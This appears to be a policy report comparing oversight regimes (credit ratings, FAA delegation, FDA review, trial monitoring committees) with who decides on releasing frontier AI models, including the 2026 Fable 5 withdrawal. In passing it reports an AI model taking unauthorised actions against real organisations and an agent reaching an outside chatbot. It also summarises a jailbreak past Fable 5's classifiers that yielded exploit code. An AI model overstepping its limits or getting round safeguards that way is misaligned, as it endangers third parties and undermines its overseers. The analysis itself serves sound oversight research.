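Charging issuers may also have had a benefit. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switch and found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. A contract with the issuer should help an agency get private information, so some of the higher ratings may have reflected better knowledge. Both findings can be true, because an agency could learn more from its clients and still lean in their favour. AI evaluators face a similar trade-off, because a developer will probably show more to an evaluator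 it trusts.

Having someone else pay would not remove the bias either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which raters paid by investors leaned towards the ratings those investors preferred, though scrutiny from more sophisticated investors reduced the effect. If Larch's business customers paid for its evaluation, those who had already built products on Larch would also want it to pass.

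Dodd-Frank, the 2010 US financial reform law, did little to change who pays the credit rating agencies. Instead, the US Securities and Exchange Commission examines the agencies and publishes a yearly report that covers their conflicts of interest (SEC, 2025). The Senate inquiry suggested that the SEC also rank agencies by accuracy. This is possible for bonds because thousands of them come due and some default. But an AI evaluator who wrongly clears a dangerous model may never be proved wrong, because a catastrophe might be unlikely in any given year even if the model makes it much more likely.

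A tester's other business with the client can also affect its independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. An honest audit could have cost Andersen the consulting fees as well as the audit fee. For this reason, some AI evaluators restrict such business in their own independence rules.

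### When the company's staff give the approval

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft design is safe, but it has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it delegates some of the work to people in the industry. Under a system it introduced in 2005, approved manufacturers choose which of their employees act on the FAA's behalf, and those employees report to company managers. Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

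The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in all.

The US transport department's inspector general found that Boeing had made the MCAS software much more powerful during development but did not send the FAA any certification documents describing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

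The House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a 2012 simulator test, and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA inside the company knew about the test, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

Internal surveys help explain this silence. Among Boeing's FAA representatives, 39% perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. When technical experts did object, managers often overruled them to protect the schedule.

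The FAA had a strict limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. But Boeing had classed an MCAS failure as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond within seconds, so a looser limit applied. An AI developer could avoid an outside threshold the same way. If a regulator set strict limits for models that help novices make biological weapons, and the developer's staff decided that Larch gave no such help, nobody would apply them to Larch.

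Besides the failure of delegation, government officials themselves misjudged the risk after the first crash, when they had the evidence and the power to stop the flights. The FAA's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

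In 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections, but it did not end delegation. The FAA also took back the job of approving each finished MAX before delivery, which is separate from approving the design. In September 2025 it began sharing that job with Boeing again, with the two issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This lets the agency compare Boeing's decisions with its own. An AI regulator could similarly judge some models itself and leave others to company staff, but with only a few major releases a year, it would take a long time to notice a difference between their decisions.

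Boeing also had stronger reasons to be careful than an AI developer has in many misuse cases. Its customers' passengers were the people at risk, investigators could trace each crash to its aircraft, and the crashes cost it billions of dollars. If commercial pressure could distort the judgement of Boeing's safety staff, AI companies have little reason to think it won't affect theirs. The safety staff at Larch's developer are in a weaker position than Boeing's representatives, who at least had a legal duty to a regulator.

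Aviation's technical methods carry over less well to AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that these methods require engineers to specify in advance how a system might fail, which they can seldom do for general-purpose AI. An AI regulator would therefore depend even more on expert judgement than the FAA does, and would have to compete with AI companies for the experts.

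### When the company tests and the state decides

A drug company designs and pays for the studies of its own product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not repeat those studies, but it reviews the company's work at several points. It has 30 days to object before the first human trial. Before the large final trials, the company can ask the FDA for a written agreement on the design, including the endpoint (the outcome that will count, such as survival after two years). Once the trial has begun, the FDA can abandon that agreement without the company's consent only if it discovers a substantial scientific problem. At the end, the company hands over data on individual patients, and FDA staff run their own analyses and can inspect the clinics. The company cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

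Under a similar system, Larch's developer could no longer set the 75% threshold alone. It would have to agree with a regulator on the threshold, the 200 questions and the number of attempts before testing began. The developer would then run the test and submit every transcript, and officials would mark the answers again and decide whether Larch could launch.

The comparison with drug approval is limited because drug companies and AI developers want different things from their tests. To win approval, a drug's sponsor has to show that it works. A careless trial, with too few patients or badly kept records, will often fail to show this, so the sponsor has a reason to test well. An AI developer hopes that a test for dangerous abilities will find none, and a careless test makes that result more likely. A regulator that copied the FDA's procedure would therefore also have to check how hard the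 developer had tried to draw out the model's abilities.

Drug regulators have the same difficulty with rare side effects. Even if none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular harm, its true rate could be as high as one in 1,000. The FDA deals with this partly by monitoring drugs after approval, and it can add warnings or seek a drug's withdrawal. That works because a drug harms patients one at a time and the company can stop selling it. But nobody can recall an AI model once someone has stolen a copy or its developer has released it for public download.

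Approval also takes time, and patients can die while they wait. In the early 1990s drug companies often waited more than two years for an FDA decision. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

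The faster reviews led to no obvious rise in dangerous approvals. For safety reasons, companies later withdrew 3.1% of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the change (six drugs) and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after (nine drugs). With so few withdrawals, the comparison could easily miss a real increase. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that were later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. These estimates depend on many assumptions, but they suggest that the earlier delays did real harm.

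Deadlines may cause problems of their own. Nicholas Downing and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2017 on 222 new treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new prominent warning or an official safety notice. These events were almost twice as frequent for treatments approved shortly before a deadline but less frequent for those reviewed in under 200 days, so speed alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Reviewers may have rushed as the deadline approached, or the treatments with the most worrying evidence may have taken longest to review.

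Industry fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, and an application with clinical data costs a company more than $4 million. Like a credit-rating agency, the FDA takes money from the companies it judges, but a drug company owes the same fee whether or not its drug is approved, and it cannot take its application to a friendlier American agency. Critics still have grounds for concern, because the FDA negotiates the fee programme's goals with the industry before Congress renews it every five years. A fee on AI developers would be safer if they had no part in negotiating what the regulator promised in return.

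An outside gatekeeper can also set a threshold that is too strict for some cases. Drug trials usually allow a 2.5% chance that an ineffective treatment will appear to work. The economists Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated that the right figure for pancreatic cancer was roughly ten times higher, because patients with such a deadly disease lose little by trying a drug that fails. By the same reasoning, the threshold should be stricter when a mistake could kill people who never chose to take the risk, as it could with AI.

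The review timeline is the hardest part of the FDA's system to copy for AI. The agency's usual target is ten months for a standard new drug and six months for a priority one. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months apart. Under a ten-month review, a developer might have several newer models waiting before it could sell the first. A drug also remains the same molecule after approval, whereas developers keep changing a model and the software around it, so an AI regulator would have to decide which changes were large enough to need a new review.

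### Limits written before the results arrive

Large drug trials often run for years. If the sponsor's managers could watch the results come in, they might stop the trial at a lucky moment or change its design to suit the drug. Sponsors therefore often appoint a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians. Its members can see which treatment each group gets and how many patients have died, while the sponsor and the doctors treating the patients usually cannot. The trial's written plan specifies when the committee should look at the results and how strong the evidence should be before it recommends stopping.

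Repeated looks at the data need special limits because each one is another chance for a false result. Suppose a drug has no effect, and the committee would announce an effect whenever the data had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. The committee has a 5% chance of being wrong if it looks once, and about a 14% chance if it looks five times at even intervals.

Statisticians have developed methods that allow several looks at the data while keeping the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. Stuart Pocock's method uses the same cut-off, stricter than 5%, at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's method starts with an extremely strict cut-off and relaxes it at later looks. The table gives the probability below which the committee would report an effect at each of five looks.

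| Look | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

A developer that runs five versions of a safety test and keeps the best result has a similar problem. The trial methods suggest that allowing a fixed number of tests, and making each one harder to pass, would be better than forbidding repeats. But statisticians could calculate the trial cut-offs because each look adds new patients to the same trial, so they know how closely successive results should agree. AI evaluators would first have to measure how closely two versions of a test agree, or set their cut-offs for the worst case.

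The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, shows what such a committee can catch. Doctors were giving heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, believing this would prevent sudden death. The FDA had approved two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, for treating irregular heartbeats, and they did suppress them. The trial compared these two drugs with a placebo, and in 1989 its monitoring committee recommended stopping both because too many of the patients taking them were dying. By the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

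The drugs had passed on a proxy measure but failed on the outcome that mattered. Nobody can check Larch's 200 questions in the same way, because it would be unethical to run a trial that counts the attacks novices carry out with a model's help. Evaluators can get a little closer to that outcome by watching novices do harmless laboratory tasks, but performance on those tasks is still a proxy.

Stopping early also has a drawback, because early results are often flukes. Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials that stopped early because the treatment seemed to work with 424 similar trials that did not stop early. On their figures, a treatment that reduced risk by 20% in the trials that continued would appear to reduce it by 43% in those that stopped early. An AI committee that paused a launch at the first alarming score would sometimes be reacting to chance, so it would need a plan to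 repeat the test quickly.

These committees normally only make recommendations, which the sponsor can reject. But a sponsor that ignores a warning about patient safety could get into trouble with the FDA, which can halt the trial and will later decide whether to approve the drug. The sponsor often chooses and pays the committee's members. The committee can depart from the statistical limits if other evidence supports doing so.

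Some committees can also report directly to the authorities. A US government institute convened the committee for AstraZeneca's American trial of its COVID-19 vaccine. In March 2021, the company announced that the vaccine was 79% effective. The committee told both the company and the government that it was concerned about outdated data in the announcement, so the company could not have kept the disagreement private. The institute made the concern public within a day, and AstraZeneca soon published an updated figure of 76%.

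An AI developer could adopt much of this arrangement without waiting for better science. It could agree on a threshold with an outside committee and let evaluators send Larch's score to that committee before any manager saw it. Finding members would be harder than in medicine, because many of the people who understand the largest models work, or have worked, for the few companies that build them.

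Speed would be a problem here too. Trial committees may meet only a few times a year, but when an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot in September 2026, staff stopped the job within hours. To handle dangers during training, a committee would have to set the limits in advance and let software or staff on duty apply them. It would have more time before a launch, but if it could only write to the chief executive, its advice would lack the force that the FDA gives a trial committee's warning.

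## Who can block a model release today?

Unlike drug companies, AI developers in the United States and the European Union do not need a regulator's approval before releasing a product. Most laws in force or enacted by December 2026 let developers set their own thresholds and penalise those who break their own rules. But the European Commission can demand that a developer withdraw a model, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreign users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This is the clearest case so far of a government stopping a frontier model because of what it might do.

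### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It sets no maximum acceptable probability for such an incident. Large developers set their own thresholds and must follow the framework they publish. If Larch's developer has published a threshold of 75%, it breaks the law by launching Larch at 79% without the safeguards it promised. But it may raise the threshold to 80% if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

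*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains why California left so much to the companies. SB 53 relies on developers to design their own precautions because they hold much of the expertise, while officials gather evidence and check the companies' claims. That is a reasonable way for a state to learn, but it leaves all five roles with the developer.

New York and Illinois have followed California. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require a yearly independent audit, which gives an outsider part of the job of judging whether the developer has complied. None of the three laws requires a state official's approval before a launch.

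### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives officials much more power. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

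The Commission can run tests, judge the results and, as a last resort, take a model off sale. But the Act does not define how much risk is too much. Its figure of 10^25 operations only determines which developers have extra duties, and under the code of practice developers define their own risk tiers. The Commission would have to set the limit case by case, usually after launch. Customers could already be using Larch while officials and the company argued about which of its scores to believe.

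### Voluntary review in Washington

Congress has passed no law on the release of frontier models. The main federal policy is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It directs several departments to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

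The government chooses a measure and sets a threshold, but crossing it only makes a model eligible for review. The order does not define a failing result, and it covers only cyber abilities. Under its terms, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Critics raise much the same objection to developers, although the NSA doesn't profit from a release. Like other evaluators, the agency has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but it could still publish the threshold.

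The framework for these reviews was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. The case for review before release is stronger for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall an open model once it is released.

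CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, can tell a developer or another agency what it finds, but it cannot block a release itself. It has separate voluntary agreements with developers, who often give it versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models.

On September 29, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on self-policing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no legal duties, although it leaves open the possibility that legislators will eventually turn its promises into law. Its outside auditors judge only whether a company's own controls work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,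 reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

| Instrument | What moves away from the developer | Who sets the threshold | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | None of the five roles | Developer | Fines for breaking its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | None of the five roles | Developer | Fines |
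| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Part of judging, through a compliance audit | Developer | No approval needed |
| EU AI Act | Running tests, judging results, release as a last resort | Developer, though the Commission can judge the risk unacceptable | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| US executive order | Choosing and running a cyber test, if the developer takes part | NSA, but only for which models to review | None |
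| White House accord | Part of judging, through an outside auditor | Developer | None |
| US export controls | Release to foreign users | Commerce, without publishing one | Licence requirement, effective at once |

### How the government stopped Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after the executive order. They share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

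Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials sent him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

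At 1 p.m. the next day, according to a source at Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. It did not, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

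The government therefore stopped Fable 5 worldwide with a power that applied only to foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to verify citizenship, it could have kept selling the model to Americans, including any American who wanted to misuse it.

Lawyers disagree about whether Commerce had even that much power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal framework plausible but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. The law firm found some factual basis for fearing foreign military use, but no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on that ground. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

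On June 26, Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5. It withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was back on sale the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that under the terms, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back.

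### Who had tested the model

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch, and none found a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company told Axios that the government had known the release date and had not objected.

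The people who stopped the model had not tested it. Sexton (2026) writes in *Check Before Launch* that Amazon alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. In July, a congresswoman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, whether his bureau had done its own analysis. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said that job belonged to another part of the department, CAISI. He insisted that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

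CAISI's view is known only through Anthropic. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that the government had judged inadequate. But they may have reached that view only after June 12, so it does not show that Lutnick overruled them.

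### Was the danger serious enough?

The government had good reasons to worry. Anthropic had said that models of this class had hacking skills too dangerous for general release, so Fable 5's safeguards were the only thing keeping those skills from the public. Amazon had got past the safeguards within days. Officials could let a model back on sale in weeks, but they could not undo an attack on a bank or a power grid. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model before they turned to export law, and Anthropic refused.

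Foreign access was a separate concern. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Herrera and Nolan write that trust had already broken down over the earlier Mythos model. Officials had approved 111 organisations to receive it, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 launched.

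Anthropic replied that Amazon's method had exposed very little. It described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-5.5 and other weaker models could find the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the one demonstration attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, so her opinion is not wholly independent. But CAISI could easily check the claim about other models by giving GPT-5.5 the same code.

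Officials were worried about what the model could do if its safeguards failed completely, while Anthropic was describing what this one failure had let through. A small calculation shows how the two are connected. Suppose that before launch there was a 20% chance that the safeguards had a deep weakness, which would let attackers use the model's full abilities. Testers always find a minor bypass in weak safeguards, and they also find one in 90% of sound ones. After Amazon's discovery, the chance of a deep weakness is

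0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 22%

The discovery has raised the chance only slightly, from 20% to 22%. If 22% is too risky, 20% probably was too, and officials should have objected before the launch. But if only 30% of sound safeguards had minor bypasses, the chance would rise to about 45%, and an urgent response would make sense.

The evidence favours the higher figure. Many security experts think that users can bypass every current model's safeguards to some degree, and the UK institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. Amazon's report was therefore a weak reason to recall the model. The underlying model's capabilities were a stronger reason, but the government already knew about them when it allowed the launch. Mythos 5 later took unauthorised actions against real organisations during a test at the UK institute, which supports the government's fear of the underlying model.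 However, the institute had switched off the model's cyber filters, so the accident is weak evidence about Fable 5's safeguards.

A short pause could still have been reasonable while officials found out how serious the bypass was. A 90-minute deadline is harder to justify, since the company says it did not know exactly what the government was worried about.

### A threshold nobody had announced

An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration. This is a kind of threshold, but officials described it only after acting on it, and it compares models with a single product but does not specify a test.

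It was also unclear what would count as a repair. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build those, so applying that standard to everyone would block every capable model. Anthropic instead trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's particular method more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Commerce accepted the classifier along with the promises to cooperate, but did not specify a level of safety that the next developer could aim for.

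On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick who had evaluated the model, whether Commerce had tested others against the same standard, and what it would take to lift the restriction (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). With a published threshold, much of this would have been known before launch.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale to rate the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score low on the first measure. The scale would help officials compare cases, but they would still have to decide which score justifies stopping a model, or the companies would be setting the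 government's threshold as well as their own.

### Would a rival have faced the same order?

Anthropic had been fighting the administration for months when the letter arrived. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The administration responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the models and labelling the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American business. After the export directive, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated, saying events kept proving the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that the same jailbreak worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no similar controls.

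This makes a political motive plausible but doesn't prove it. The government could also have treated the models differently because Fable 5 was built on a model more capable than GPT-5.5. If it had wanted to punish Anthropic, it might also have kept the controls in place for longer than 18 days.

OpenAI soon faced restrictions too. On June 26, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The public launch followed on July 9. "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal," wrote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Still, OpenAI could plan a staged launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product from its customers within hours.

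The Fable 5 directive has also made voluntary review harder to refuse. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the route in the executive order. The bureau can apply this pressure even though the order bars reading the relevant section as a licensing scheme, because another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. One person familiar with the directive described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

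Commerce acted about a day after Jassy's call, which counters one common objection to state gatekeepers, that governments are too slow for AI. But it could move that fast partly because this kind of letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. Those reviews might have caught a mistake or a political motive.

### What CAISI can afford

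Sexton considers CAISI's budget of about $15 million too small for it to assess models systematically. Spending $500,000 on each of 30 models a year would leave nothing for designing new tests. METR and Redwood's six-day investigation of the Hugging Face break-in took about $400,000 in AI usage credits alone. The FDA collects more than CAISI's whole budget from four drug applications with clinical data. Anthropic plans to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its work with Accenture.

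CAISI has done valuable work with little money, such as finding the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. It can also call on other parts of the government, including the NSA, which has far more money and expertise in hacking. But the executive order asks the NSA to test only cyber abilities, so the order does little to help CAISI with biological weapons or models that escape human control. Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year.

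After the controls ended, Anthropic promised to fill some of the gap by assigning technical staff to work alongside government evaluators and giving them a large amount of computing power. This should improve the tests, but the government will depend on a developer's staff and computers to judge that developer's models. More money for CAISI would reduce that dependence, but it would not give CAISI a say in the final decision, which in June was Lutnick's to make.

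## Which proposals would take the decision out of the developer's hands?

Between June and December 2026, AI companies, members of Congress and advocacy groups published plans for taking some of the five roles away from developers. The plans differ mainly on whether anyone outside the company should be able to stop a release, and few specify what test result should stop it.

Anthropic wants to give the release decision to a government agency. OpenAI would make government testing compulsory but leave the decision with the developer. A bill in the House of Representatives would have government-licensed private firms check the largest developers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body in July 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends audits of varying depth, without a veto.

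The table shows who would fill each role. An industry body could take many forms, so its row describes a simple version in which companies agree on a standard and each applies it to its own models.

| Design | Choosing the measure | Running it | Setting the threshold | Judging whether the model has met it | Deciding on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency with power to block | Developer, and an independent evaluator | Developer and evaluator | The law, in words only | Developer and evaluator | Developer, unless the agency or a court steps in |
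| Compulsory government testing | CAISI, with developers' help | CAISI and developer | Developer | Developer, after CAISI reports | Developer |
| Licensed private verifiers | Developer, and a verifier whose methods the government approves | Developer and verifier | The law, in words; the developer, in its framework | Verifier | Developer, unless the commerce secretary steps in |
| Industry standards body | The body | Developer | The body | Developer | Developer |
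| Graded audits | Developer and auditor | Developer, with the auditor's checks | Developer, or an outside standard | Auditor | Developer |

In every row, the developer can launch unless somebody intervenes. A drug company, by contrast, has to wait for permission.

### A government agency that can block a model

Amodei wants the government to block dangerous models the way it grounds unsafe aircraft, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June. Anthropic (2026) details this proposal in its *Advanced AI Framework*. Developers would test their own models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and for automated research that could make those risks worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, test the company's most capable models, and say publicly whether it agreed with the company's risk estimate.

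The agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found that the company's models pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

It could then fine the developer, bar it from deploying new models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already on sale.

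This plan would give someone with no stake in the revenue the power to stop a model's release. It would also give evaluators more leverage in negotiating access. A company can now limit an evaluator to four days of access through a chat window. Under this plan, the agency could respond by blocking the company's next launch.

The plan's main weakness is that it doesn't define "significant risk" numerically. As an optional safeguard against abuse, Anthropic also suggests that the agency should not act on its own assessment of the risk. If Larch's evaluator called the risk moderate but the government's biologists thought it was grave, this safeguard would prevent the agency from acting as long as the paperwork was in order. The evaluator would in effect set the threshold, and a different evaluator could apply a different one to the next company. If the evidence was unclear, Larch would stay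 on sale because nobody would have found a significant risk.

Without the safeguard, officials could act on their own judgement, as they did when they forced Fable 5 off the market two days after Amodei's proposal. Anthropic suggests other protections that would leave the agency freer to assess risk. The agency might have to sue the developer instead of issuing an order. In an emergency it could impose temporary measures, which would lapse unless a court upheld them. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could appeal quickly.

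Amodei (2026) extended the idea in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under his proposal, government agencies or organisations they license would have to test frontier models (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The government could stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it. That would cover cases like the Hugging Face break-in, which mainly involved a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell.

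The condition for blocking a model would be an "unacceptable risk to the public", which is no more precise than "significant risk". Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". That process could specify who signs an order and who hears the appeal, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is unacceptable.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before using it this way. Outsiders can easily check the dates, but someone has to decide which models are capable enough to need a waiting period.

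In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) distrusts the source of these ideas. Replying to an earlier essay by Amodei, he agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a good reason for Congress to write its own rules rather than copy Anthropic's, but a weaker objection to an agency with a veto, which could block Anthropic's models too.

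*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have the government go to court to halt a model's development, internal use or sale. The developer would get a hearing before a judge, which Anthropic did not get in June. But the judge would need a standard to apply, and could hardly write one for biological weapons during an emergency hearing. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were also working in September on a federal power to block unsafe models and a legal duty of care for AI companies. Their draft would override state AI laws.

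Amodei opposes most such overrides. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. The second position would address Sacks's concern that official approval might replace liability.

### Compulsory testing without a veto

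OpenAI's June 2026 plan for a federal law would leave the release decision with the developer. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to test the most capable models before their public release and recommend safeguards, but its job would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response before deciding whether to launch.

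Under this plan, a mistaken government test could not keep a useful model off the market, and no official could hold one back for political reasons. The Institute accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim. The public would also learn what CAISI had found, including results the developer disliked. That would improve on voluntary testing, which developers can decline.

The plan is weakest when CAISI is busy. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked people or equipment, the developer could launch without penalty. Suppose the deadline is 45 days, each test takes 30, CAISI can test two models at a time, and three developers submit models on the same day. CAISI would start the third test after day 30 and finish it on day 60, but the third developer could launch on day 45 with the test half done. A developer that expected a bad result could submit its model in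 a busy month.

The Institute suggests replacing this automatic permission with a time-limited extension. In the example, 15 extra days would be enough. Developers would still be protected from a review that never ended, as long as CAISI could not keep extending the deadline.

Even if testing finished on time, each developer would still set its own threshold for whether a model was safe enough, and could change it, because OpenAI's plan does not define "severe risk". The developer could launch if CAISI's findings were ambiguous. It could also launch if they were alarming, as long as it published a reply. OpenAI relies on liability to discourage such a launch, but the Institute points out that a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack.

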